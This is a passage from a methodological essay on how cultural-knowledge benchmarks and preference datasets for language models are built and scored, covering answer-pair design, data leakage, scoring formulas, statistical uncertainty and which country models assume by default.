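A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that six of the 24 models count as top-tier and that the makers drew the dispreferred answers at random from all 24. A reward model that always recognised a top-tier model's writing but had no cultural knowledge, and guessed when several answers qualified, would choose correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing. If twelve models counted as top-tier, the figure would be 47%. These are upper limits, because no real reward model recognises authors that reliably. But the best of the existing reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 76.5%, and some of that could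 come from a preference for good prose. The makers could remove the clue by having the same model write all four answers, once from the right notes and three times from wrong ones.

CARB also treats each language as one culture, including Arabic. According to ArabPref, Saudi Arabia bans alcohol, while most restaurants in Lebanon serve it. An answer written from the right "Arabic" notes may still be wrong for a user in Beirut. The values questions have the same problem within a single country, because people there disagree and even the right reference can at best describe the majority.

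### Filters that remove the hardest answers

ArabPref and CARB both used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to check that their wrong answers were really wrong. The software turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues had the model write a preferred answer again if it was not similar enough to its reference, and they dropped any dispreferred answer that was too similar to the right reference. Liang and colleagues set a similarity limit of 0.80 for the options in their multiple-choice questions. If two options exceeded it, they replaced one with the custom of a different country.

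The filters catch cases where a model with the wrong notes still produces the right answer, but they probably also remove some of the best dispreferred answers. For example, the forehead and cheek versions of the grandmother answer would probably be too similar to pass, and so would many of the Sinhala pairs in Global PIQA. A similarity limit makes the items easier because the answers have to differ more.

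The filter on CARB's preferred answers favours those that stay close to the reference in wording and content. A correct answer that draws on other knowledge, as a local person's might, could score too low and go back for rewriting.

### Pairs that record something other than custom

Two other datasets often appear alongside these, but their pairs are mostly about something else.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, studied harm such as stereotypes and insults aimed at a culture, and built a test and a separate set of preferences for training. For the test, they took questions from the World Values Survey and had a model without safety training turn each into about 25 offensive ones. They kept the questions that GPT-4 judged harmful and that a toxicity detector scored above a threshold. Seven students for each of 11 cultures then checked the remaining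 questions.

Many of these questions have little to do with any one culture. About 625 are the same for all 11 cultures, apart from an opening such as "Specifically in Bengali culture". About 5,640 others are specific to a culture, such as one that asks how Arab xenophobia keeps Arabs from adopting new technology. Even with these, a model can avoid harm without knowing anything about the culture, because a polite refusal is safe in any culture.

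The preference set uses feedback from annotators of different cultures. After training on it, one small model, Mistral 7B, gave harmful answers 3% of the time, down from 72%. A model that had only learned to refuse rude questions could show the same drop. Banerjee and colleagues built the shared part of their final test from questions that most of their models had answered harmfully, so failure rates on that part overstate how often the models fail on such questions in general.

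IndoPref, by Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), is an Indonesian set of paired answers on several subjects, written by people. According to Liang and colleagues, its preferences mainly concern how natural and how good an answer is. If two answers recommend the same wedding present, an annotator can still prefer the one in better Indonesian. Developers need such data because stiff translations put users off. But a model that does well on IndoPref has only shown that it writes good Indonesian, and may not know what to bring to a wedding in Java.

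### Clues to the dispreferred answer

The birthday question shows what each method would produce. The answers in this table are invented.

| Dispreferred answer | Where it occurs | For the birthday question | How a model could reject it without knowing the custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's lower-graded answer | CARE | Two vague lines suggesting a clock | It is shorter, or a weaker model wrote it |
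| The opposite of the custom | ArabPref | Turning up with nothing, or with an unsuitable present | It sounds rude anywhere, or the wording condemns it |
| Another country's custom | CARB, and two options in most ArabPref multiple-choice questions | Expecting him to unwrap the present at once | It mentions signs of the other country; in CARB, a weaker model may have written it |

With graded answers, the clue to which one is preferred is general quality. Strong models tend to write better on every subject, so their answers will often be preferred. An evaluator can measure how much this matters with a rule that ignores the text and always picks the answer from the model with the higher average grade. If the rule gets 75% of the pairs right, a reward model's score of 78% is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. The most useful pairs are those in which a generally weaker model gave the better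 answer, as a small Chinese model might on the clock question, because the usual signs of quality then favor the wrong answer.

ArabPref mostly avoids this clue because Gemini wrote both sides of each pair, but the wording can still reveal which answer is preferred. In the sample pair about gifts in Egypt, anyone could choose correctly without seeing the question. The discouraged behaviour is to arrive with nothing or to give "extravagant or inappropriate gifts", and no culture recommends inappropriate gifts. The preferred answer is also nearly twice as long, at 22 words against 12. It calls the home "Egyptian", while the other answer just says "a home", and it gives an instruction ("Bring a small gift"), while the other only describes an action ("Arriving empty-handed").

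This is only one pair, and the makers presumably picked it because it was clear. A more basic weakness is that the opposite of a polite custom is usually rude, and much of what is rude in Egypt is also rude in Norway. Arriving at a dinner empty-handed would look bad in many countries. An opposite tests cultural knowledge only if the custom itself would surprise an outsider. For example, some people in the Gulf expect a guest to refuse a gift at first, while the opposite, accepting it straight away, would seem polite to most Europeans.

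Liang and colleagues wanted each option in their multiple-choice questions to describe only what people do, so they told a model to remove country names, adjectives such as "modern" or "traditional", and verdicts such as "regarded as disrespectful". Evaluators could usefully apply the same instruction to pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers.

The clean-up may not have worked every time. The annotators' instructions include a question about language use in Morocco. The right option mentions "Moroccan Arabic", one wrong option recommends the Jordanian dialect, and another refers to Syrians. A model could answer correctly just by matching "Morocco" to "Moroccan". The example may be an early draft, but it shows the kind of clue the clean-up has to remove. A wrong option that borrows a custom from another country tends to include that country's names, dishes and greetings too.

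Even a custom borrowed cleanly from another country might not be a wrong answer. In ArabPref, the preferred greeting for Jordan is to stand up for elders, shake hands warmly and ask how they are. For Kuwait, it is to stand up for elders and wait for them to make the first move. Many Jordanians would surely find the Kuwaiti version courteous. Liang and colleagues ran into this problem and, on the annotators' advice, cut some questions from four options to three so that only one would be right.

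The best of these dispreferred answers seem to be borrowed customs that native speakers have confirmed are wrong, such as the handshake in the Kalahi question and the "Western default" in the Igbo test. They also resemble a mistake that models are likely to make, applying the manners of a familiar country to a less familiar one. Makers could produce such answers in bulk by combining parts of the three methods. One model would write both answers, one from the right notes and one from the wrong notes. Software would remove names and verdicts and even out the lengths. Native speakers would then check both that the preferred answer fits and that the other doesn't.

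### Keeping training pairs out of the test

A developer who trains a model on answer pairs and then tests it on similar pairs may be measuring only how well it memorized the training pairs. The risk is greatest for sets like ArabPref, where one model has paraphrased the same custom several times.

Suppose Gemini wrote five versions of the advice about gifts in Egypt. In one, the guest brings pastries, in another fruit, and in a third "a small token such as sweets". If the makers then randomly assigned 80% of all pairs to training, which is about ArabPref's proportion, a version in the test set would almost certainly have at least one of the other four in training. The chance that all four were also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model could get the test version right because it had been trained on the same answer in slightly different words. Removing near-duplicates wouldn't help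 much, since good paraphrases differ in wording.

Liang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the data before Gemini wrote anything. They assigned each combination of country and aspect, such as gifts in Egypt, entirely to either the training set or the test set. All the paraphrases of one piece of advice are therefore in the same set. They also built the multiple-choice questions only from test combinations, so no option repeats a training answer.

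This is good practice, but some leaks remain because the aspects overlap. "Gifts", "Gift-Giving of Sweets" and "Bringing Dates or Fruit to Hosts" are separate aspects, as are "Serving Elders First (Meals)" and "Serving / Seating Elders First". If Egypt's "Gifts" is in the test set and Egypt's "Bringing Dates or Fruit to Hosts" is in the training set, the model has more or less been trained on the answer. Splitting the data by country and category would prevent most of these leaks, but not all, because the two aspects about elders are in different categories, dining and hospitality.

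Norms also overlap between countries. A model trained on Saudi Arabia's rule against alcohol will probably answer correctly about Kuwait, which bans alcohol too. This could count as either a leak or a fair generalisation. The same assumption would produce wrong answers about Lebanon, where alcohol is legal, so scores for countries that differ from their neighbours are more informative.

Dividing the data by topic also doesn't control for style. Gemini wrote the training pairs and the test pairs from the same kinds of sources, so any clue in the wording is likely to be in both. If preferred answers tend to be longer and to name the country, a model can learn that from a pair about taxis in Tunisia and use it on one about mourning in Oman. This might be one reason the Jais model improved so much at writing answers after training on ArabPref while its choices barely changed. It may have learned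 what a good ArabPref answer looks like. To rule this out, a developer has to test the model on a set that other people made differently. For example, a model trained on ArabPref could be tested on CARE's Arabic questions, or the reverse.

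## How a pair becomes a score

An evaluator needs a rule for turning a model's behaviour on each item into a number. The choice of rule can change a model's score greatly. On Kalahi, for example, the small model Falcon 7B scored 27% by one rule and 70% by another.

### Comparing probabilities

A language model can assign a probability to any text that might follow a prompt, so an evaluator can test it without having it write anything. Montalan and colleagues gave each model a Kalahi question and calculated the probability it assigned to each prepared answer. These probabilities are tiny, so the researchers used their logarithms, which are negative and closer to zero for more probable text.

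A long answer is usually less probable than a short one just because it contains more text. To correct for this, they divided by the answer's length in bytes, which in Filipino is nearly the same as the number of characters:

s = ln p(answer, given the question) ÷ length in bytes

They then calculated two scores, both adapted from TruthfulQA. For *MC1*, the model gets one point if the best answer has a higher s than every irrelevant answer, and otherwise nothing. For *MC2*, they calculated what share of the total probability went to the relevant answers. If they used the length-adjusted probabilities here too, as their description suggests, the formula is:

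MC2 = sum of eˢ over the relevant answers ÷ sum of eˢ over all the answers

The table works through the grandmother item. The first three answers and their lengths come from Kalahi, while the wave and all the probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Length in bytes | ln p | s | eˢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand to forehead (best) | 85 | −68.0 | −0.80 | 0.449 |
| Hand to forehead, worded differently (relevant) | 79 | −64.8 | −0.82 | 0.440 |
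| Handshake (irrelevant) | 29 | −24.7 | −0.85 | 0.427 |
| Wave (irrelevant) | 40 | −33.2 | −0.83 | 0.436 |

The best answer scores −0.80, higher than both −0.83 and −0.85, so the model gets the MC1 point. Its MC2 is (0.449 + 0.440) ÷ 1.752, or 0.507. Without the division by length, the handshake answer would have scored highest by a wide margin, because it is about a third as long.

Montalan and colleagues scored each answer separately because the order of options in a list can sway a model's choice. But the three Filipinos who set the human baseline saw the options side by side and picked one. People and models therefore did somewhat different tasks, which makes the gap between their scores harder to interpret.

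### Comparing a written reply with the references

Montalan and colleagues also had the models write their own replies. They then used software to measure how similar each reply was to the prepared answers, and calculated:

score = highest similarity to any relevant answer − highest similarity to any irrelevant answer

A positive score means the reply is closer to a fitting answer than to an unfitting one. The published figures appear to be the share of questions with a positive score.

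The weakness of this method is that similar words can give opposite advice. Suppose the relevant answer is "Take her hand and slowly touch it to your forehead", the irrelevant one is "Shake hands with your grandmother", and the model writes "Take her hand and shake it". Five of the reply's six words occur in the relevant answer and only one in the irrelevant answer. If similarity is measured as the share of matching words, the score is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.67, which counts as a clear success even though the model recommended a handshake.

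Kalahi's similarity measures are more elaborate, but some would make the same mistake. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so it can give credit for synonyms. That helps in Filipino, where one root can take many forms, but BERTScore may still rate a forehead and a handshake as quite similar.

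### Kalahi's results in 2024

Montalan and colleagues tested nine small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the older models' results are still useful for seeing how the scoring rules behave.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Written replies, BERTScore | Written replies, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 46.0% | 0.5065 | 66.7% | 57.3% |
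| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 0.5070 | 71.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 43.3% | 0.5062 | 68.7% | 53.3% |
| Sailor 7B | 42.7% | 0.5056 | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.7% | 0.5056 | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| SEA-LION 2.1 8B | 40.0% | 0.5051 | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 30.7% | 0.5062 | 56.0% | 48.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 26.7% | 0.5018 | 70.0% | 19.3% |
| BLOOMZ 7B1 | 25.3% | 0.5012 | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| Guessing | 24.3% | – | – | – |
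| Native speakers | 89.1% | – | – | – |

On MC1, BLOOMZ got 38 of the 150 questions right, when guessing would have got about 36. The best model got 69.

Scores differ most between rules for the weakest models. Falcon's replies scored higher by BERTScore than those of SeaLLMs, which led on MC1. BLOOMZ scored 62.0% by BERTScore and 6.7% by ROUGE-L for the same replies. Many of its replies may have shared no words with any reference, so their ROUGE-L similarity to both the preferred and dispreferred answers would be zero and the question would count as a failure. These figures support Montalan and colleagues' advice against relying on any single measure.

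They also conclude that models whose makers claim support for Filipino do better. The four with claimed support (SeaLLMs, Qwen, Sailor and Aya) average 40.7% on MC1, against 35.3% for the other five. But BLOOMZ and Falcon account for the whole difference, because the other three of those five average 41.6%.

### Why MC2 hardly moves

MC1 scores span 21 percentage points, while all MC2 scores lie between 0.501 and 0.507. The MC2 scores could be taken to mean that the models had almost no preference for fitting answers, and Montalan and colleagues suggest that the differences in probability may be insignificant.

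If the MC2 scores use length-adjusted probabilities, though, much of their narrow range comes from the formula. For example, if two 60-character answers have s values of −0.80 and −0.85, the difference over the whole answer is 60 × 0.05 = 3. The model is then e³, or about 20, times as likely to write the first as the second, yet MC2 for this pair would be only 0.512. By the same arithmetic, an MC2 of 0.507 means very roughly that a fitting answer is five times as probable as an unfitting one of equal length, and 0.501 means it is 1.3 times as probable.

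An MC2 of 0.507 doesn't mean that the model would give fitting advice 50.7% of the time. A model with no preference can score above 0.5, although Montalan and colleagues treat any such score as a sign that the model favours relevant answers. If a question has four relevant answers and three irrelevant ones, a model with no preference gets 4/7, or 0.571. If 3 of 150 questions were like this and the rest were balanced, its average would be 0.5014, which is more than BLOOMZ scored.

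The narrow band also shows how much MC1 magnifies small differences. A model gets a full point if the best answer ranks first by any margin, so a slight rewording could change the result on a close item. An evaluator could check for this by publishing each question's margin along with the score.

MC1 and MC2 rank the models in nearly the same order. Montalan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between them, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The figures in their table give only 0.84, probably because Aya's MC2 is a mistake. It is identical to Qwen's, although Aya's MC1 is much lower. Replacing it with 0.5023, Aya's MC2 when they left out the user line, raises the correlation to 0.99.

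### Newer scores for Kalahi

Kalahi is now part of SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages with a public leaderboard. Its scores there are not comparable with those from 2024.

First, the task has changed. AI Singapore (2025), which runs SEA-HELM, describes Kalahi as a multiple-choice test with most relevant, relevant and irrelevant options. The model picks an option instead of being scored on the probabilities it assigns to the answers. This makes closed models easier to test, because their makers seldom let outsiders see the probability of a given text.

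Second, as *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) explains, SEA-HELM adjusts its results for guessing. The usual formula is:

adjusted score = (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

This formula changes the 46.0% from 2024 to 28.7%, and the native speakers' 89.1% to 85.6%. Comparing a new adjusted score with the old unadjusted one would understate how much models had improved.

Published summaries also tend to combine Kalahi with other tests. *SEA-HELM* (2025) gives a nine-billion-parameter SEA-LION model 67.2 for Filipino as a whole. *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) turns Kalahi's 150 questions into multiple choice and puts them in a "cultural knowledge" category. The best of its 27 models scored 76.8% in that category, but the category also includes translated general-knowledge questions, a test of word meanings and local exams, with questions such as what a green arrow on a traffic light means.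 The 46% is almost certainly out of date, but we can't tell from these averages by how much.

### Picking the best of several answers

Each question in CARB, the test for reward models, has one preferred answer and three others. Zhang and colleagues count a question as correct only if the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the others score 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the question counts as correct. If the 0.9 were 1.3, it would count as wrong, even though the preferred answer would still score higher than two of the others.

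Picking the preferred answer from four is harder than picking it from two, and by more than the drop in chance accuracy from 50% to 25% suggests. A reward model that wins each comparison 80% of the time, independently, wins all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). In practice the comparisons are related, because a preferred answer that is hard to recognise tends to lose several at once. Still, the top score on CARB, 76.5%, could come from a model that would win about 91% of single comparisons, so it isn't directly comparable to a score on simple pairs.

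### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry formula

An evaluator can also do without prepared answers and compare two models directly. Both answer the same questions, and a person or an LLM judge picks the better reply to each. The win rate is:

win rate = (wins + half the ties) ÷ number of comparisons

If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 80 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses on 150 questions has a win rate of 95 ÷ 150, or 63%. Judges sometimes favour whichever reply comes first, so a careful evaluator runs each comparison in both orders and counts a tie if the verdict changes. Running both orders doesn't measure how closely LLM judges agree with native speakers.

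A model's win rate depends on which model it is compared with, whereas prepared answers at least provide a fixed standard. If one model tells a child to shake her grandmother's outstretched hand and the other tells her to ignore it, the first will probably win, even though its advice is also wrong in her culture.

To turn many such verdicts into scores, developers generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

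P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the forehead answer scores 2 and the handshake answer scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the forehead answer 73% of the time. With scores of 3 and 1, the prediction is 88%. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts it on many pairs so that its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same question matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 mean the same as 2 and 1. A reward of 2 on a question about weddings therefore can't be compared with a reward of 2 on a question about funerals, and a high reward doesn't guarantee that an answer is acceptable. An evaluator can usefully count how often the preferred answer gets the higher reward.

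The formula also puts every answer on one scale for everybody, which is a problem when the fitting answer depends on culture. For example, the fitting answer to ArabPref's question about couples holding hands in public differs between Lebanon and Egypt. If a developer pools equal numbers of judgements from both countries without naming the country in the question, the choices will split about evenly. The reward model will then give both answers nearly the same score, even though every annotator had a clear view.

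### Grading against a rubric

Some evaluators avoid pairs altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of Indian culture with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English. Experts from across India, 261 in all, wrote the questions and an ideal answer for each. They also wrote a *rubric*, a list of things that a reply should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is:

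score = points for the criteria met ÷ total points available

For the grandmother item, a rubric might give five points for touching her hand to the forehead, two for explaining that this shows respect, one for doing it gently, and two for not suggesting another greeting. A reply that only says to touch her hand to the forehead would meet the first and last criteria and get 70%. A fluent reply that talks about respect for elders but recommends a gentle handshake would get 30%.

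Unlike a single choice between two answers, a rubric shows which part of a reply was wrong. It also needs no dispreferred answer, so the model has no badly disguised wrong option to spot. But the weights are a matter of judgement. If the experts had given five points to respect and two to the gesture, the handshake reply would have got 60%. The experts also have to write a new rubric for every question, and the result still depends on how well a model applies it.

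### How many items a score needs

Whichever rule an evaluator uses, a small test gives an uncertain result. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary if the maker drew a new set of similar items, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The best model on Kalahi scored 46% on 150 items, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points, so the model's true score could reasonably be from 38% to 54%. The six models that scored between 40% and 46% could therefore be in almost any order, although all six did clearly better than BLOOMZ and Falcon.

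Even this margin is optimistic, because many of Kalahi's prompts are variations on the original 84. If a model did equally well on every variation of a prompt, the test would in effect have 84 items and the margin would be nearly 11 points.

Results by category are much less certain. If 150 items are divided equally into five categories, each has 30, and the standard error near 50% is about 9 points, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points. Kalahi's smallest theme has only four prompts, so a model can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on it. A margin of 5 points near 50% requires about 384 items in each category that matters.

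When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can get more out of a small test by looking only at the questions that just one model got right. Suppose one model gets 69 right and the other 60. If there are 25 such questions, the first model won 17 and the second 8. The gap of 9 is 1.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of 25, so equally good models would often produce a gap this large by chance. If there are only 11 such questions, the first model won 10 and the second 1, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The totals are the same in both cases, so test makers should publish the results for each question.

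Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so chance also affects their replies. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which covers a test for sexist and homophobic bias in Filipino, reports that scores changed with the random seed, the number that fixes these choices. The test's makers therefore averaged the scores from several runs. Montalan and colleagues instead always took the model's most probable next word, which makes the score repeatable but tests only one of the replies a user might get.

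### When the same people judge many replies

Human judgements are not independent. One person may like long replies, and one question may make a particular model look good to everybody. If an evaluator treats every judgement as separate evidence, the result will look more certain than it is.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, dealt with this by using a *mixed-effects* analysis. They had turned answers to international values surveys into about 500,000 training pairs for 20 countries, and wanted to know whether people would notice the difference in a model trained on them. In the main comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan each read 10 questions with two replies, one from the trained model and one from the original. They chose the reply that was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The analysis used this formula, where p is the probability of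 choosing the trained model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall preference + participant + question + country

The last three terms adjust for differences between people, questions and countries. For example, the adjustment is positive for a participant who tends to choose the trained model, and for a question on which most people choose it. The method estimates how large these differences are and takes them into account when calculating how certain the overall preference is.

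Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people would choose the trained model 66% of the time. If they had treated their roughly 1,040 judgements as independent, the 95% range would have been about 63% to 69%. Their reported test statistic implies a range more than twice as wide, about 59% to 72%, which still shows a clear preference for the trained model.

People chose the trained model 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which could be chance. In a second comparison, 72 people in India and Brazil judged it against a model trained on an existing set of human preferences. They chose it 57% of the time overall, which could also be chance.

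No statistical method can correct for the choice of questions. Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 questions on which an automatic test had found the largest difference between the two models' replies. They argue that this favours neither model, because the test measured values and not quality. Even if they are right, selecting these questions makes any preference easier to see. On ordinary questions, where the replies are more alike, the figure would probably be closer to 50%.

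### Items kept because a model fails them

Test makers often keep questions because current models get them wrong, since a test may otherwise be too easy by the time it is released. OpenAI tried each IndQA question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed. Branco and colleagues told the annotators of their Portuguese set that ChatGPT and similar models should ideally answer the questions wrongly. Zhang and colleagues also filtered CARB's questions by difficulty.

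This *adversarial selection* makes a test harder, but it is unfair to the models used to select the questions. Suppose models A and B can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and the maker keeps only the 400 that A fails. A now scores 0%. If B's knowledge is unrelated to A's, B can answer 60% of the remaining questions. If the models tend to fail the same questions, B might answer 30%. Either way, B looks far better than A, and A looks ignorant of the culture even though it could answer most of the original questions.

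OpenAI acknowledges that its filter could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. It plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, but the filter can distort that comparison too. If a model had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and its maker kept only the questions it failed the first time, its score on those questions would rise from 0% to about 60% on a retest without any change to the model. Real models are more consistent than this, but some of the failures that got a question into IndQA must also have been bad luck. A later OpenAI model that took no part in the selection would therefore beat GPT-4o by more than it had actually improved.

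The guideline of Branco and colleagues is only an ideal, so its effect is probably smaller. On their set, Gervásio 70B, a model adapted to Portuguese, scored 39.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.8%. The annotators were trying to defeat models like Gemini, and with 327 questions the four-point gap could be due to chance anyway. Llama 70B, the general model that Gervásio's developers adapted, scored 25.7%. Comparing Gervásio with Llama is safer because the guideline doesn't single out either of them.

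A maker who wants hard questions can select them with models that will not appear in the results, or with a mix of models from several companies. It also helps to report scores on both the filtered questions and a random sample of the unfiltered ones. In the example above, A and B would each get about 60% on the random sample, and readers could see that the filter had caused the gap.

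## Controlled comparisons of question wording and translation

Two culture tests usually differ in their subjects, writers and scoring as well as their wording, so researchers who want to measure the effect of wording have to change it and keep the rest the same. Branco and colleagues nearly did this with their Portuguese set, Tuguesice-PT. They tested seven models on it and on a translated set, asking every question with and without a country cue. The cue raised one score by 42 points, and its effects suggest a different conclusion from the one Branco and colleagues drew.

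### The Portuguese experiment

Both sets have one correct answer per question and no dispreferred answer, so the experiment provides evidence about how to write the questions in a paired-answer test, but not how to write the answers.

Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the 327 questions in Tuguesice-PT, and a separate team checked them. The guidelines covered three things:

- **Form.** A question should be short and ask for one fact, not for a list or a yes or no.
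- **Point of view.** The wording should be Portuguese as used in Portugal, and anyone who grew up and went to school there should know the answer.
- **Difficulty.** The writer should ask as in casual conversation, without mentioning Portugal or using proper names. The answer should differ from the one a Brazilian or another Portuguese speaker would give. Ideally, ChatGPT should get it wrong.

One approved question is what year the republican revolution took place. The guidelines rule out asking which Portuguese city is called the "Venice of Portugal", because that question names the country.

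The translated set comes from BLEnD, which reused questions across countries. Annotators translated a question written for another country, such as one about the most popular indoor sport in Spain, replaced the country's name with that of their own country and wrote a new answer. Branco and colleagues did the same for Portugal, machine-translating some of BLEnD's questions, correcting the Portuguese and adding answers to produce the 232 questions of BLEnD-PT.

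The seven models included Llama and its Portuguese adaptation, Gervásio, each in 8B and 70B versions, so comparing the two shows the effect of the Portuguese training. Sabiá 7B is adapted to Brazilian Portuguese.

The country cue was a short persona. It told the model to assume it was a Portuguese person, born and raised in Portugal, that its currency was the euro, and that the question was about Portugal and its culture. It also told the model to use the grammar and vocabulary of Portugal. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words.

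| Model | New set, no cue | New set, with cue | Translated set, no cue | Translated set, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
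| Sabiá 7B | 8.0% | 27.8% | 19.8% | 31.0% |

Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines produce a better test. Without a country cue, Gervásio 70B beats Llama 70B by 14 points on the new set but by less than two on the translated one, so the new set seems better at detecting a model that suits Portugal. They also argue that country cues inflate scores, and that sets like BLEnD hide a model's poor fit by including them.

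The new set does spread the models out more. Without the cue, scores span 30 points on the new set and 15 on the translated one, excluding Sabiá, which came last on both. But the claim about detecting specialised models depends on a single pair, the two 8B models. They differ by five questions on the new set and three on the translated set, and either gap could be chance.

### Knowing the answer or assuming the country

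With the cue, the 14-point gap disappears. Llama 70B scores 63.3% and Gervásio 70B scores 60.9%, a difference of eight questions that could be chance. Llama could evidently answer about as many questions without the Portuguese training. That training seems to have changed which country the model defaults to when none is named, and there is no sign that it added to the model's knowledge of Portugal.

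The question about the republican revolution shows how this can happen. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889. A model that answers 1889 may be able to give both dates but have answered as if the user were Brazilian. This is reasonable, since Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, but the guidelines penalize it by requiring an answer that differs from the Brazilian one.

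Each model's score without the cue, divided by its score with the cue, roughly measures how often it defaulted to Portugal on the questions it could answer. This ratio is 65% for Gervásio 70B, 46% for Gemini and 41% for Llama 70B. The other four models are between 24% and 29%. Gervásio 8B is one of these four, so the same kind of training had much less effect on the smaller model.

Testing without a cue makes sense because people in Lisbon don't start their questions with "in Portugal", and a Brazilian date is no use to them. Branco and colleagues could therefore argue that the country a model assumes is part of cultural fit. But a wrong assumption and missing knowledge have different remedies. A developer whose users are all in Portugal can correct the assumption by putting the persona in the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The persona raised Llama 70B's score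 by 38 points, while the Portuguese training raised it by 14. The persona would have helped little if the model had lacked the knowledge.

Adding the cue hardly changed scores on the translated set, but this does not show that translation makes a bad test. BLEnD's method puts the country's name in the question, so for most items the cue probably added no new information. The kind of question also differs. BLEnD's questions are often about what people usually do, such as what young people in Spain drink at a nightclub. Several answers may be right, but the scoring accepts only the expected words, which may be why the three best models all stayed between 50% and 55% with or without the cue.

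A fairer experiment would add "in Portugal" to the new questions and remove it from the translated ones. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a way to do the removal. A language model deleted the country from BLEnD's multiple-choice questions and kept the rest of the wording. With all four versions, evaluators could separate the effect of naming the country from the effect of translating.

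The persona also signals which variety of Portuguese to use. A bus is *autocarro* in Portugal and *ônibus* in Brazil, and a model that gives the Brazilian word can fail even if it has understood the question. This may explain why the table shows a gain of 11 points from the persona for Sabiá, the Brazilian model, on the translated set, although Branco and colleagues describe the gains on that set as between 0 and 3 points. Some of the gains on the new set could also be due to vocabulary, so "in Portugal" would be a cleaner way to specify the country.

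Other cues are less detailed than a full persona. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) compares conversations with no cue, with indirect cues in earlier messages, and with the sentence "I am from" followed by a country. It finds that models can work out the cultural context and still not use it in their answers. A test that compares only a bare question with a full persona would miss this failure, which is probably common in real conversations.

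### Which country models choose

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 open questions about culture in 24 languages. Each question had a gap for the place, as in "What values shape family life in region/place?", and they prompted the model to choose a place. A second model then listed the countries in each answer. It was correct about 98% of the time on the 264 answers the researchers checked.

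The answers in Portuguese contained 7,719 references to countries where Portuguese is an official language, and 6,199 of these were to Brazil, so at most a fifth were to Portugal. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash's low score on Tuguesice-PT without the cue. Gemini was one of the eight models tested, but the pooled figures don't show how often it chose Brazil.

The countries referenced depended heavily on the language of the question. On average, 66% of references were to a country where that language is official, but the figure was 31% for English and 83% for Assamese. Japan was the most referenced foreign country overall, followed by the United States.

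The Japanese result is surprising, but we can probably learn little from it about ordinary users. Someone told to pick any country and describe its festivals may well pick Japan because it makes a good example, but they would not assume that a stranger asking about festivals is Japanese. *DiSCo* (2026) found a different preference when models chose among options from 12 cultures with no context. They chose British or American options about 35% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from an even split.

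*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use with *LocQA*, a set of questions whose answers depend on the country. It tested 32 models in 12 languages with questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?", without naming a country or telling the model to choose one. In the 11 languages other than English, about half the responses included the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, because other countries sometimes have the same rule as the United States.

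Most of these American answers were unnecessary additions to a correct local answer, such as the American dialling code listed for a Korean user. This happened in 17.5% of responses, and in another 6.5% the model gave only the American answer. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, replied with the date of the US Constitution.

Replies that list answers for several countries complicate scoring. Under the rule that Branco and colleagues used, "1889 in Brazil, 1910 in Portugal" counts as correct, although the reply doesn't identify which country the user means. A model that answers for only one country is marked wrong if it picks the wrong one. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made them list more answers, and that the models whose lists grew most also gave more American answers than before.

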